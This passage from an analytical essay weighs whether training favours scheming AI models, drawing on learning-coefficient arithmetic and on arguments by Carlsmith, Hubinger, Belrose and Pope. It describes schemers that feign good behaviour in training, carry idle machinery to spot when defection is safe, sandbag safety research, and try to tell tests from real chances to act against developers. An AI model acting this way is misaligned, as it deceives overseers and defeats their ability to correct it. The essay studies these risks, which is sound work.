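Carlsmith expects SGD to reuse much of the world model when it turns a concept into a goal. The formula gives a reason to think that this reuse adds little to λ. Suppose an error w in some parameter raises the loss by Aw² because the model predicts the world less well, and by a further Bw² because it pursues the wrong thing. The total is (A + B)w², so the parameter adds 1/2 to λ, as it did before it had a second use.

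The second use changes only the curvature, which affects the constant term. It lowers the log of the mass by 0.35 nats if B equals A, and by 2.3 nats if B is 99 times A. Neither figure grows with n. The effect could be smaller still if the parameter gets its precision from pretraining on trillions of tokens and its role in the goal matters only on a hundred thousand preference pairs.

If the intended model builds its goal entirely from parameters that both models need to set precisely anyway, and the schemer saves nothing elsewhere, Δλ is zero (the last row of the table). The first 50-parameter estimate is then irrelevant, because only the number of *additional* parameters that need precise values matters. Carlsmith suspects there are very few, but nobody knows how trained models turn concepts into goals.

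### The reasoning that scheming requires

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that discussions of simplicity have usually been about the goal alone, rather than all the weights involved in pursuing it. λ is a property of the whole solution, so it also reflects any parameters that a schemer needs for its extra reasoning. In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith wrote that this extra reasoning seemed more important to him than the simpler goals that scheming allows.

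During training, a schemer must realise that good behaviour serves its goal and work out what the trainers want. If this takes 60 precisely set parameters that the intended model doesn't need, and the simpler goal saves 50, then Δλ is 25 − 30 = −5. With a million samples, the odds are 10^30 to 1 against the schemer, so a modest change in the parameter count reverses the result.

Hubinger answers that this reasoning takes computing time but no additional weights, and a similar answer applies to λ. A capable model needs general planning ability anyway, so the planner's parameters already have to be precise. If a schemer uses the same planner to decide to behave well, the extra use adds little or nothing to λ. The formula doesn't penalise running time, but *The behavioral selection model* lists speed as a separate consideration, since reinforcement learning may favour models that pursue reward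 directly without reasoning about why it is useful.

A schemer may also need machinery that stays idle during training, such as a way to recognise when it is safe to stop cooperating. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that training might remove this machinery because a model without it would be simpler. But λ doesn't measure this kind of simplicity. If the machinery never affects behaviour in training, its parameters can take any values without raising the loss, so models with and without it can belong to the same flat region.

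The odds then depend on the share of the region in which the machinery works. Suppose it needs 50 otherwise unused parameters, each within a particular tenth of its range. It then works in only 10^(−50) of the region, at every n. This is again a fixed penalty for precision, like the one in Solomonoff's theory, even though the parameters are continuous. In their comparison of an aligned and a misaligned solution, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that the lower-order terms cancel, but these terms don't cancel if only the misaligned solution needs idle machinery.

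This penalty also depends on how the schemer works. A planner that the model uses throughout training might handle the decision to defect as one more planning problem. In that case the schemer needs no idle parameters, but its planner has to generalise correctly to a situation that training never included.

### A schemer that makes mistakes

Everything so far assumes equal loss. Very few mistakes are enough to cancel even a schemer's large advantage of Δλ = 25. At a billion samples, the λ term favours the schemer by 518 nats, which offsets an average loss gap of only 5 × 10^(−7) nats per sample. If each mistake adds 5 nats of loss, the schemer loses its advantage after about 104 mistakes. Under the fixed factor of two per bit, its advantage would be only 35 nats, and about seven mistakes would cancel it.

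Such mistakes are plausible. *The behavioral selection model* notes that schemers may struggle to distinguish a test from a real opportunity to act against their developers, and that training may remove them if they guess wrong. They may also have reasons to perform badly on purpose, for instance on safety research. A schemer that never makes these mistakes or underperforms on purpose in training has no loss gap, but this requires good judgement as well as a suitable goal.

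The gap can also favour the schemer, as in the earlier example of raters who prefer wrong answers. If flaws in the reward raise the intended model's loss above the schemer's by just 10^(−6) nats per sample, a billion samples favour the schemer by 1,000 nats, which is more than the whole of Carlsmith's estimate amounts to.

### When the sign of Δλ is uncertain

We have seen reasons why Δλ could be large and positive, close to zero, or negative. For illustration, we can model our uncertainty about Δλ as a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 5.

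If the constant is zero, the schemer has the greater posterior mass whenever Δλ is positive, which has a probability of about 58%. Inserting the mean, Δλ = 1, into the formula would greatly overstate our confidence that the schemer is more probable, because with a million samples it gives odds of a million to 1 in the schemer's favour.

The extreme odds and the weak overall conclusion are compatible. At a million samples, the odds lie between 100 to 1 for the schemer and 100 to 1 against it only if Δλ is between −1/3 and 1/3. Our distribution gives this a probability of about 5%. In the other 95% of cases, the odds are more than 100 to 1 in one direction, but we don't know which. Averaging the odds would be even more misleading than using the mean of Δλ. At a million samples, the average is about 10^1042 to 1, because a few extreme values of Δλ dominate it.

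If the constant is not zero, the probability that the schemer is favoured changes with n. The table shows the effect of a constant that favours either side by 50 nats.

| n | Constant favours the intended model | Constant favours the schemer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 19% | 90% |
| 10^6 | 30% | 82% |
| 10^9 | 39% | 75% |
| 10^12 | 44% | 71% |
| Limit | 58% | 58% |

As n grows, a constant of any fixed size matters less and both columns approach 58%, though they are still far from it at a trillion samples. More data can therefore make the schemer more or less probable, depending on the constant, even if our beliefs about Δλ stay the same. In the limit, only the sign of Δλ matters. A mean of 5 with the same standard deviation would raise the limit to 84%, as would a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1.

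A smooth distribution gives no weight to the possibility that Δλ is exactly zero. If we give this a 40% chance and keep the normal distribution for the remaining 60%, then in the limit the λ term favours the schemer with probability 35% and the intended model with probability 25%. In the other 40% of cases, the constant determines the odds, and more data of the same kind doesn't change them. These probabilities concern the posterior. If SGD follows posterior odds only loosely, the favoured model may be less dominant in actual training runs than the formula suggests.

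### Belrose and Pope against counting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, rejects starting from a prior of this kind at all. It compares counting schemers to counting networks that memorise, and supports the comparison with the case of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit those examples perfectly, and almost all of them give wrong answers on other sums, but networks trained on this problem do generalise.

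Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to all possibilities when we have no reason to prefer any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If they are "the model schemes" and "the model doesn't", each gets 50%, whereas counting goals can make scheming almost certain. They also doubt that networks have a separate slot for a goal, since training a whole network for its task usually works better than combining reusable parts. Without such a slot, a difference of 50 parameters between two pointers would have no clear meaning.

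Their objection to simplicity arguments is similar. Like Carlsmith, they warn against using "simple" to mean "probable". If simplicity refers to the actual biases of neural networks, they think the evidence counts against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

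Carlsmith replied with an example. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he went golfing last week, in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, wouldn't change that by much. Similarly, we can tell that SGD has biases because it avoids overfitting, but we still need to know whether those biases favour schemers. One obvious candidate is a bias towards simplicity, which leads back to the argument in dispute.

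Hubinger objected that the comparison with overfitting counts functions when it should count their implementations. A simple function can have far more implementations than a complicated one, because implementing it leaves more bits free. He therefore counts infinite strings of program code, with each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Suppose that the simplest aligned goal takes 30 bits to specify. Giving a model some long-term goal takes 20 bits, and specifying which one takes another 15. Each particular schemer then takes 35 bits, so it is less probable than the aligned model. But any choice of the last 15 bits gives a schemer, so the total probability of schemers is 2^(−20). The probability of the aligned goal is 2^(−30), so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of a schemer.

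This argument is valid for the prior that Hubinger uses, but the result for a network depends on whether the schemer goals are connected. If the last 15 bits correspond to parameters that can vary freely, they add nothing to λ and the argument still holds. If the goals are separate and every bit is critical, each bit lowers a model's log-odds by about 10 bits at a million samples. The odds then favour the aligned model over any particular schemer by about 50 bits. Counting all 2^15 schemers reduces this by only 15 bits, so the odds still favour the aligned model by about 35 bits, even though the description lengths haven't changed.

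One commenter noted that the argument also assumes only one non-scheming goal does well enough in training. Many goals closely correlated with reward might do well enough, and not all of them would be dangerous. Hubinger agreed. If several non-scheming goals do well enough too, the number of schemer goals gives scheming less of an advantage.

The two sides agreed on more than the post's title suggests. Hubinger accepted that counting functions is wrong, and said that we should count over the network's parameter space instead, but that we don't understand that space well enough to do so. The other side replied that the correct version would use the distribution from which training draws the initial parameters, and that this would no longer be a counting argument. On both positions, the dispute is about volumes in parameter space.

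The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought that the post refuted a common but mediocre version of the counting argument, and that a version based on compression or singular learning theory "basically works". He expected networks to develop general-purpose search, with something like a slot for a goal, for the same reason that they generalise instead of memorising. But he also said that neither search nor the biases of networks are understood well enough for a formal argument, and he doubted that such search makes current architectures simpler. Even if he is right about search, the intended model could also use a planner that can pursue many goals, so this alone doesn't make Δλ positive.

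Scherlis and Belrose (2025) have since estimated such volumes in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They estimate the probability that a random draw of parameters lands near a given network and behaves similarly. They treat the negative logarithm of this probability as the network's information content, and find that it increases as language models train. Their results fit what they call the volume hypothesis, that networks generalise well mainly because simple functions take up more volume and training is sensitive to volume.

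Unlike λ, a volume measured in this way includes the constant factors, so it could differ between two solutions even if Δλ is zero. It could also reflect the precision that idle machinery needs, if the test of similar behaviour covered situations in which that machinery becomes active. But researchers would need a trained example of each model, as they do to estimate λ, and would also have to count any separate regions that contain other versions of the same solution.
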